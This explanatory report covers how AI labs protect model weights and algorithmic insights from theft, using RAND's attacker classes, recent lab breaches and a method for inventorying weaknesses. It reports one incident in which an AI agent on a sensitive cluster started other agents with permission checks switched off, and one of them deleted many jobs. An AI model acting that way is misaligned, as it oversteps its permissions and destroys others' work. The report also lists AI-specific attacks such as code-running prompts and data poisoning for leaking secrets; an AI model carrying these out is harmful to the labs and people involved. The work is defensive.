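# Protecting AI model weights from espionage: ranking security weaknesses by probability of exploitation and cost of repair

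## Model weights, the people who want them, and how well labs are protected

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the multipliers and offsets in that arithmetic. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts them on a vast quantity of example text until the output is useful. The lab then has the weights as a set of files, which run to terabytes for a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its day. Anyone who has these files and enough computers can run the model.

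Weight security is the part of information security that aims to prevent unauthorised copying of a model's weight files. It became a subject in its own right around 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies tying a model's capabilities to the precautions it required. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND (2024) after interviewing 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies. They focused on weights because a stolen copy would give away more than anything else a lab could lose, and because this theft is comparatively easy to prevent, since the files are large and very few uses of a model require anyone to read them whole. A model's architecture (the plan of its layers) is harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it and many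 staff have to know it.

### What a copy gives a thief

RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before spending what it cost to train GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the gap between these costs explains why model weights attract thieves. Almost all of the expense is the lab's earlier spending on computing, data and research, including failed experiments, which a thief avoids.

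A stolen copy also lacks the safeguards labs use with customers, such as monitoring use, closing accounts, and running separate programs called classifiers that block dangerous requests. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public but limited Mythos 5 to invited organisations because of its skill at hacking. The two have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a company document, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's.

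Once someone has copied a model's weights, the lab cannot take the copy back. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview, then a closely held model, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Cancelling a key ends that kind of access, but it doesn't remove a copy of the weights from somebody else's computers. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

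A thief who has the weights of a frontier model still needs specialised processors to run it. A few machines are enough for a handful of users, but a large service needs a data centre. Stolen weights are therefore worth most to someone who already has the hardware, such as a state or a rival company. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but RAND considered this harder to protect than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

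Stolen weights also become outdated as the lab develops better models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which staff were already using heavily for coding and data generation. A lab's most valuable weights may therefore belong to an unreleased model, and a thief who had taken Mythos 5 would have been behind the lab from the start. To build a successor, the thief would need the lab's algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that leak by different routes from the weights.

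On balance, the motive to steal model weights seems to be growing. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the newsletter Platformer observed in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that the incentive to steal the company's weights had risen significantly. Anthropic also says that theft becomes more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes its models harder to imitate, because lawful and semi-lawful ways of getting at the models' abilities become harder to use.

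This kind of imitation is called distillation. A rival collects a model's outputs in bulk, often through accounts that break the provider's rules, and trains a separate model on them to resemble the original without obtaining its weights. Anthropic treats distillation as a current threat, and its September 2026 report on misuse named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

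### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, where each level is the security a system needs against the class with the same number. The budgets below are for a single operation.

| Class | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
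|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | several days | up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | several weeks | up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | several months | up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | a year | up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion | SL5 |

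The classes describe operations, and their labels only give examples of who might carry them out. The same intelligence service can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. The threat to a lab therefore depends heavily on how highly an interested state ranks it as a target, since an OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. OC5 operations are rare even for the most advanced states. According to figures RAND collected, the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Estimates of North Korea's yearly spending ranged from about $400 million to $800 million, so a billion-dollar operation would take more than a year of its budget.

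The budgets in the table make state attackers look more constrained than they are, because a state can reuse tools it has already developed. RAND gives $500,000 as an illustrative cost of buying or developing a tool to exploit a certain kind of flaw in the Chrome browser. A security team may conclude that few attackers would spend that much, but a state that already has the tool can use it against another target for far less.

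OC3 is also a mixed class of criminal gangs, terrorists and disgruntled employees, whose strengths have little in common. An employee may have no hacking skill but a valid login to the system that holds the weights. RAND's experts scored the most capable member of the class for each type of attack, so defending against "OC3" means defending against both the best gangs and the best-placed insiders.

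RAND gave each security level a benchmark, a list of measures that a lab at that level should have in place. The experts had estimated how feasible each attack route in a catalogue was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each measure against an attack route to the lowest level whose matching class could feasibly use that route, and adjusted the lists after further rounds of consultation so that one failed control would not expose everything. SL1 corresponds to an average technology company with commonly used security tools. By SL3, the benchmark covers the interfaces through which people and programs may use a model, so that they can get answers from it without being able to copy the whole weights file.

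RAND's experts largely agreed about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 could do but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, where the evidence is weaker. Several of the national security specialists said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counting known cases will underestimate the strongest attackers. For the same reason, RAND thought its own scores might well be too low.

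The framework is still the common standard at the end of 2026. Reviewers grade labs by it, and journalists report the grades. But its feasibility scores describe 2024, and AI has since changed what a small team can do. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model. The three people in the headline are closer in number to OC2 than to OC4. Breaking into a lab falls far short of stealing its weights, and one case proves little about the whole class. But if three people with good tools can do what used to take ten, a defender who sorts attackers by headcount and budget will place some of them a class too low.

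On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI-driven program called Artex to enter sensitive networks of the CIA and the FBI. The program automates attacks and lets its users move quickly from one organisation to the next, according to *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post. China has historically denied allegations of cyberespionage. In June, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers affiliated with China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year.

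### Where the labs stood in December 2026

On the same day, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. By RAND's definitions, that is roughly enough to keep out criminal gangs but not a competent intelligence service. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) reported that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council staff member who has since examined both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs' spending on cybersecurity didn't match what they say about the risks of their models. She thought they could do much more and should be required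 to.

Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact grade, because outsiders can't see much of what distinguishes a lab at SL3, such as who can read the weights, through which interface, and who would notice if someone copied them. Reviewers without access could have graded the company too low or too high. The objection does little to help Anthropic on state espionage, however, because the company had already conceded that point.

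An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the company's protections for model weights, which it calls ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution, before it had determined that the model required them. As ai.rud.is summarises the appendix, ASL-3 aims to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, and so are states that attack with novel chains of zero-days, flaws for which the software's maker has no fix yet. Anthropic acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar of stopping such attackers. It does not claim that its safeguards would stop them, but calling them out of scope does not mean that it considers their attacks unlikely.

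ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards. RAND put insiders into OC3 alongside criminal gangs, so SL3 requires defending against both, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. A lab could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 on insiders alone, which is one way it could be graded "just below". This gap is concerning because the experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant threat, though they disagreed about many others.

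Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights. Two people must approve access, staff log in with hardware security keys from authorised devices, and anyone with a privileged cloud identity must reauthenticate every hour. Other controls limit which programs may run, where cloud storage may be located, and which network locations privileged commands may come from. The company also divides its network into segments and monitors it centrally for unusual activity.

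The remaining control, a limit on outgoing bandwidth, works because the files are so large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and that the systems holding them can send out no more than 10 megabytes a second. Exfiltration, or copying the weights out of the lab, would then take about 56 hours, even if the thief had the whole connection and nobody noticed. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take more than three weeks. The limit gives the people watching the network time to act, but it cannot prevent a theft by itself, and it does nothing about someone who walks out with the weights on a storage device.

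It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the ten controls work, because the public version of the report has redactions in the caveats to six of them and doesn't identify which six. An incident described elsewhere in the report suggests why caveats might be needed. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by the automated monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. One of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but when it published the report, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all activity on such clusters. The incident was not an attempted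 theft, but an outsider who had taken over that employee's account could also have used AI without being logged or monitored.

Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. New computing capacity keeps coming online at outside providers with uneven security, and each new site is another place to attack. The models' abilities are also improving faster than the defences, which helps any attacker who can use the models. Before its models can greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to complete several steps, including a set of "moonshot" security projects aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers (OC5 in RAND's terms). For now the gap remains, including for unreleased models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2 and found it unacceptable that a model of that strength had only ASL-3 protection.

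A lab at about SL3 that expects OC4 or OC5 attackers has more weaknesses than its engineers can repair in a year, and some of the repairs would slow down everyone else's work, so its defenders have to choose which to make first. They list the weaknesses, counting any gap in software, configuration, procedure or staffing that an attacker could use. They estimate how likely each one is to be used in a theft, and by which attackers. They also estimate the money, staff time and inconvenience each repair would involve, and compare these with how much it would reduce expected loss, which is the probability of a theft in a given period multiplied by the harm the theft would do. They rank the weaknesses by this comparison, fix the top ones first, and check that the repairs were made and still hold. Then they revise the list, because new data centres, employees and attack tools will have changed it.

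## Making the inventory of weaknesses

The inventory begins with the weights and works outwards. A team that begins with its scanning tools gets thousands of findings, many about machines that offer no route to the weights. When RAND asked experts to score attacks, an attack counted as a success only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so control of a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. Defenders can use the same test to decide what belongs in the inventory, but first they have to know where the weights are.

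### Finding every copy and everyone who can read it

RAND considered five environments in which a lab has to protect a model: the cluster that trains it, the machines where researchers fine-tune and study it, the servers that run it for the lab's own staff, the servers that run it for customers, and the premises of another organisation that runs it on its own hardware. A lab that rents computing from several cloud companies may have some of these environments in more than one place, each with its own backups.

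Training also leaves copies of the weights behind. The system saves checkpoints at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work, and a late checkpoint can be almost as good as the finished model. RAND warned about leftover checkpoints and about copies that a researcher made for a few days and forgot. Other organizations have lost data through extra copies. Attackers got Uber's user data from backups stored less securely than its live service. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

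A search for files the size of the original model will miss some useful copies, because they can be much smaller. Models still perform decently with 4 bits for each weight. If the original uses 16 bits, the compressed version is a quarter of the size, so the hypothetical 2-terabyte model that took 56 hours to send out would take 14. RAND said that in models made of many specialised parts, of which only a few run at a time, a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. The map should therefore include compressed and partial copies.

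For SL2, RAND gave labs a choice between preventing unauthorised copies and searching the network for them regularly. Prevention gives a lab a better inventory of copies, because a search covers only the machines the team knows about, whereas requiring approval for each new copy creates a record of where the copies went. By SL3, RAND wanted the weights in a few centrally managed locations, with several people, including a senior executive, approving every full copy.

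The team then lists everyone and everything that can read each copy. The list needs to include staff with permission to open the files, as well as anyone who can edit the code that handles the weights, change the permission settings, or use the decryption keys. Experts told RAND that even in well-defended systems, a few people in operations or the legal department may have emergency access to all the keys. This worried RAND because such access bypasses most of the other defences, and people in some of these departments know little about technology.

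Programs belong on the list too. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights, so whoever controls such a tool can read the weights. The same goes for AI agents that run under an employee's account, like the ones that deleted other people's computing jobs on Anthropic's cluster.

Even a simple count of these readers is informative. RAND's SL3 benchmark would let 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A lab that finds 600 people on its list is well above both RAND's figures and the stricter limit.

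### Tracing the attack paths

An attack path is a sequence of weaknesses that leads from outside, or from an ordinary staff account, to a stolen copy of the weights. It is easiest to trace backwards. The team picks one copy and one person or program that can read it, then asks what an attacker would need to control that reader. It repeats the question for each answer until it reaches something that any outsider or employee already has. The team then traces how the attacker could get the weights out, past the bandwidth limit and the people watching the network.

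The breach of LastPass, a password manager company, followed a path of this kind. An employee's home computer had a media program with a flaw that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. The attackers used the flaw to install software that recorded keystrokes, then used the employee's password to reach sensitive company material. An inventory of company machines would have missed the home computer. A scanner might have found the old media program, but the scan would not have shown that it mattered more than other outdated programs because the employee typed that password on the same machine.

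Writing one entry for each weakness is more practical than writing one for each attack path, because the number of paths grows faster. If there are three ways to take over an engineer's laptop and four ways to get from the laptop to the weights, there are twelve paths but only seven weaknesses. Each entry can note the paths the weakness lies on, which also helps with the ranking later, because one repair can close several paths.

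Some entries will be exposures in which nobody has found a flaw yet. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit. If a server that holds weights accepts connections from the whole office network for no good reason, it belongs on the list even when all its software is up to date.

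### RAND's 38 attack vectors as a checklist

People who trace attack paths from memory tend to find the kinds of attack they already know. A good way to check for missing ones is RAND's catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, sorted into nine categories. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of a successful real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public.

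| Category | Vectors | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Outdated software, flaws without a complete fix, zero-days |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceptive emails, weak or reused passwords, keys left in code |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws and backdoors in encryption, login and permission systems |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Wrong settings, extra copies, neglected ways to log in |
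| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, prompts that make a model run code, attempts to rebuild a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Ways into isolated networks, signals that leak from equipment, wiretaps |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Server rooms, stray USB devices, laptops in hotel rooms, armed break-ins |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Equipment and services, outside code, vendors with access to data |
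| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, planted job candidates, pressure through investors |

Attackers have already used most of the vectors. In 2012, hackers got into Dropbox with an employee's reused password, which had leaked in a breach of LinkedIn. Criminals posing as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London installed keystroke recorders on its computers, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The attackers who exposed the financial information of 110 million Target customers first broke into the retailer's heating and air conditioning contractor. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who disagreed with US policy towards Central America, and she spied inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. None of these people wanted model weights, so the cases show that the routes work, but not how often anyone would use them against a lab.

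For each copy of the weights, the team checks all 38 attack vectors and records the result, even if it found nothing. Otherwise, an empty category may just mean that nobody looked. Such oversights are most likely in the non-digital categories. RAND's experts mostly agreed about software flaws and stolen passwords, but their views on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence varied widely, and a lab's own engineers probably know these subjects less well too. Strength in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one complete path to the weights.

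Eight of the vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A lab still working towards SL3 can mark them as out of scope for now, but should keep them on the list if it expects state attackers. RAND also assumed that there were vectors its experts did not know about. The AI-specific category most needs additions, because labs have since given AI agents much more access to their systems.

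### Where findings come from

No single source of findings covers the whole checklist. The main ones have different blind spots.

| Source | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scanners | Published vulnerabilities, missing updates, passwords left in code | Unregistered machines, bad procedures, misuse of legitimate access |
| Red teams | Paths that work in practice | Anything outside their time, skill or agreed scope |
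| Design reviews | Excessive access, reliance on a single control | Differences between the design and what engineers built |
| Staff reports | Shortcuts, forgotten copies, worrying behaviour | Habits that everyone takes for granted, problems people fear to raise |
| Incident reviews | Weaknesses that have already caused trouble | Thefts that nobody noticed |
| Suppliers | Flaws in their products, breaches of their own systems | Flaws they haven't found, mistakes in how the lab set up the product |

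Scanners are cheap and find many problems. In early 2024, automated scans detected known vulnerabilities or other security problems on about 40 per cent of websites. But scanners mostly check machines against a catalogue of published vulnerabilities and common mistakes, and most weaknesses specific to a lab will never be listed there. CVE numbers exist so that everyone who uses a product can recognise the same flaw and install the same fix. If a lab's backup job copies checkpoints to the wrong place, no one else has the problem and no vendor can issue an update, so nobody has a reason to assign a number.

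RAND's catalogue of 38 attack vectors gives a rough idea of how much a list of published vulnerabilities leaves out. Only two of the vectors are by definition about publicly known software flaws, one covering flaws with a fix and the other flaws without a complete one. Published vulnerabilities can play a part in several others, such as attacks on login systems or machine-learning software. But a bribed engineer or an overly broad permission never gets a vulnerability number. RAND therefore told labs, as early as SL2, to search for weaknesses specific to their own systems as well as install other people's fixes.

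Red teams can find these weaknesses if the lab gives them enough access. For SL3, RAND recommended an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the design and the code, and employee credentials so that it could act as an insider. A team without credentials must spend much of its time getting in, and may never reach the systems that hold the weights. For SL4, RAND added a test in which testers start from the server that stores the weights and look for ways to get information out, while a program on the same server keeps trying to contact the internet.

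Testing catches mistakes that a design review misses. Many classified government networks are designed to have no connection to the internet, and their operators run automated tests to confirm this. One expert told RAND that unintended communication still occurred on such networks about 300 times a year.

Staff see things that outsiders can't. According to a US Department of Defense report that RAND cites, in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of exfiltration, people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only convicted employees, and many people who behave oddly steal nothing, but it suggests that colleagues often have information that would be useful if they had somewhere to report it and somebody acted on it.

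Incident reviews are the most concrete source, but a clean record is weak evidence of safety, since most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Suppliers know their own products best, but they have suppliers too. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through an outside vendor with access to Okta's systems. From there it could reach 366 companies, many of which had probably never heard of the vendor.

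### The Cathedral intrusion

Anthropic had its own supplier problem in October 2026. The Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, had got into the company's internal systems. Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral said the agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

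Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contact details for some customers and partners and some basic user account records. According to a longer account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic said they did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, the code of its AI systems, or the weights. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix.

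The two companies disagree about the significance of the intrusion and about Cathedral's conduct. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It wrote in its draft report that weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the bounty's rules, and not fully disclosed what it did inside the systems. Cathedral said that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

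On the evidence so far, Cathedral's warning goes further than its findings, because access to sales and personnel systems is still far from access to the weights. But Anthropic's own defence is the best argument for including suppliers in the inventory. The company said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's software and failed. If so, Cathedral needed only hours to break into the suppliers' software after days of failure against Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because each side of the dispute supplied one of the figures, but both agree that Cathedral got in through suppliers' software, which an inventory limited to Anthropic's own code would have left out.

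Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. According to 凤凰网, he said that every company struggles with outside applications that connect to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. It was the second such case that year. In April, contractors at data-labelling vendors got access to Mythos Preview.

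Business systems can also help an attacker reach the weights without any technical connection to them. RAND notes that an attempt to recruit or pressure an employee often begins with a search for people who have access and are vulnerable. The salaries, job offers and meeting transcripts in business systems would make that search much easier.

For each supplier, the inventory should record what data it holds, which accounts its software has inside the lab, what those accounts can access, and what would stop working if the lab suddenly switched the software off. For SL3, RAND wanted any supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the lab. Few makers of sales software are likely to manage that, so limiting what their products can access will often be more realistic.

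### Writing an entry

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a risk register, a log of the system's security risks, but leaves its format to the lab. Seven fields are enough for most purposes. For example, an entry could record as a weakness that a supplier's monitoring tool can read the checkpoint backups, although it needs only their sizes and dates.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Asset | Checkpoints of an unreleased model, in the backup store at the second cloud provider |
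| Path | Supplier's network → monitoring tool's account → backup store → backup network, which has no bandwidth limit |
| Precondition | Control of the tool's account, which six of the supplier's staff can use |
| Attacker class | OC3 and above, including an insider at the supplier |
| Evidence | Permission list of 9 November; the red team used the account to open a dummy file on 12 November |
| Owner | Head of storage engineering |
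| Date | Found 9 November 2026; last checked 1 December 2026 |

Listing the precondition keeps people from overrating the weakness. Here an attacker must first take over a supplier's account, so the weakness is less urgent than one any employee could use. The evidence field should show whether somebody has tried the path or only suspects it works. If the red team had only read the permission list, it would not have known whether some other control would block the dummy file.

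The owner should be a named person or post with the authority to change the system, because a weakness assigned to a whole department tends to go unrepaired. The date matters because a weakness may be fixed or get worse after it is recorded. For example, an engineer may have removed the permission since November, or the supplier may have given the account to twenty more people.

### Duplicates, combinations and theft of the list

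A single weakness can enter the list many times. For example, a scanner might report an outdated program on 400 servers, the red team might report the template engineers used to build those servers, and an employee might complain that nobody updates the template. These 402 findings are about one problem. Duplicates make other entries harder to find and, more dangerously, if someone closes one duplicate, colleagues may assume the problem is gone. A reasonable rule is to merge two findings if the same repair would remove both, and otherwise to keep them separate, however similar they look.

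Weaknesses that are harmless alone but serious together are harder to spot. At a hypothetical company, any employee can start a temporary server, temporary servers can read one backup store, and their outgoing traffic is exempt from the bandwidth limit. Three teams own these settings, and each could reasonably call its own minor, but together the settings let any employee copy the weights from the backup store out of the company.

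RAND acknowledged that its scores for separate attack vectors don't capture an attacker's skill at combining them. A lab can partly make up for this by keeping minor weaknesses in the inventory and regularly reviewing together all the entries that concern the same copy of the weights, whoever is responsible for them. The reviewer needs access to the whole inventory, which must be closely protected because it would also be very useful to a thief.

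Collections of this kind do leak. In 2017, a leak of CIA documents known as Vault 7 showed that the agency had zero-days for phones, computers, routers and web browsers. Chinese hackers acquired a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret, and used it at least four years before its public discovery. Also in 2017, an employee of Heathrow Airport in London dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of the airport's security patrols, the locations of its cameras, and plans for protecting the Queen.

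A lab's inventory would be especially useful to a weight thief, because it describes complete paths to the weights and the repairs that nobody has made yet. The lab should protect it almost as strictly as the weights. The inventory is easier to steal in one respect, because a bandwidth limit that slows the theft of weights would barely delay a text file of a few hundred kilobytes. RAND's SL4 benchmark has labs designate the details of their weight security as sensitive, but a lab with such an inventory has reason to do so well before it reaches SL4.

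Protecting the inventory means keeping the full list out of chat, email and the ordinary system for tracking engineering work. Owners can see only the entries they have to repair, a handful of people can see the paths that connect entries, and the system that holds the list logs everyone who opens or exports anything. Working demonstrations of an attack belong in a separate store. So do details of hidden alarms, such as fake weight files that alert the security team when anyone opens them, because RAND advised keeping these secret from most employees. Under these restrictions, engineers who can't see the list will report things that are already on it, and an owner who sees only one step of a path may not understand why the repair is urgent. The people who hold the full list have to explain the urgency to the owner, usually in person.

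## Leaks through chat, documents and staff access

Even if a lab restricts access to its list of security weaknesses, its staff discuss many of them every day in chat, email and shared documents, where they also discuss their research. Anyone who copies this material can harm the lab.

The messages reveal algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to these insights. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A rival that stole a year's worth of methods might therefore train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing.

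The messages can also help an attacker steal the weights later. Engineers paste in passwords and access keys to get a colleague working again, post diagrams of how systems connect, and tell each other what is broken. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, about 5.5 of every 1,000 saved changes contain an unprotected password or key. At that rate, engineers at a hypothetical lab who saved 2,000 changes a day would make about 11 such changes daily. A message naming the account that can access the checkpoint backups would save an attacker much of the work of finding an attack path.

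If the lab knows what a thief has read, it can change the exposed passwords and fix the exposed weaknesses, but it can't take back a training method that a rival has learned. Some methods lose their value within weeks anyway, because other people discover them too.

### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its AI from an online forum where employees talked about the company's latest technologies. Two people familiar with the incident told the New York Times that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reprints the Times account.

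OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also told the board, but not the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They kept the breach private because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, because they thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to another country's government.

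The public learned of the breach about 15 months after the staff did, when the New York Times published its report on 4 July 2024. OpenAI then said it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). By then the breach had caused arguments inside the company. Some employees feared that China could steal OpenAI's technology in the same way, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had sent the board a memo about weak security.

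The executives' reasons had little to do with how much the stolen material was worth. Customer records matter for privacy, but a competitor would probably rather have the design discussions. It also matters little that the hacker acted alone because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a thief who lacks the computing power to use an insight can sell it to someone who has it. The executives' view was easier to defend in 2023, when models were much weaker. As late as June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thought the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands. Anthropic could not plausibly say the same of Mythos 5, which it offers only to invited organisations.

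### Why insights are harder to protect than weights

The weights are large files on servers, and RAND's SL2 benchmark already calls for keeping them off laptops. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat, whiteboards and people's memories, and some of the most valuable are very small. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

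The report's catalogue has 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from RAND's work on weights and six are new:

- drawing secrets out of an employee in apparently innocent conversation
- getting them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

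Only the last of these requires any skill with AI, and some require no equipment. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers read sensitive information off screens and desks in 91 per cent of attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes. A few lines of code or a diagram may be enough to convey a method, though nobody could steal a terabyte of weights this way.

The experts were most worried about people, including employees who reveal something at a conference without realising it is secret. They also thought even amateurs (OC1) could exploit exposed passwords, wrong settings and former employees, because doing so depends more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

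The lab's own AI tools can leak insights too. If an assistant can search all of a lab's code and documents, it may answer an employee's question from files that the employee has no permission to open. Restricting chat channels likewise does little if the assistant can read all of them. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, that let attackers extract code and passwords from private projects.

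Stolen insights take more work to exploit than stolen weights because using them requires the computing power, data and engineers to train a model. But a developer with those resources can use the insights to improve every model it trains afterwards. Other AI developers and the states that back them would therefore gain most from a lab's chat archive.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, on the same scale as SL1 to SL5. Each level adds to the ones below it and assumes that the lab already has the corresponding protections for its weights. A lab may choose different levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 and ISL2 respectively. From ISL2 upwards, the main tool is the compartment, a group of people and files that outsiders can't see into.

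The report illustrates the levels with the example of Dr Chen, who selects training data at a fictional AI company and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop.

| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gains through her | Burden on the lab |
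|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files | Everything any employee can read | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary | Her own team's files and the summary | Minimal |
| ISL3 | An authorised researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer | The same, but attempts to collect more may set off an alert | Noticeable |
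| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden marker that identifies her copy | The same, even with full control of her team's servers, because each compartment has its own encryption keys | Changes how the lab works |
| ISL5 | An administrator passes on her request, and two people carry the summary over on a storage device | Only her own compartment | Severe, with no remote work and possibly living on site |

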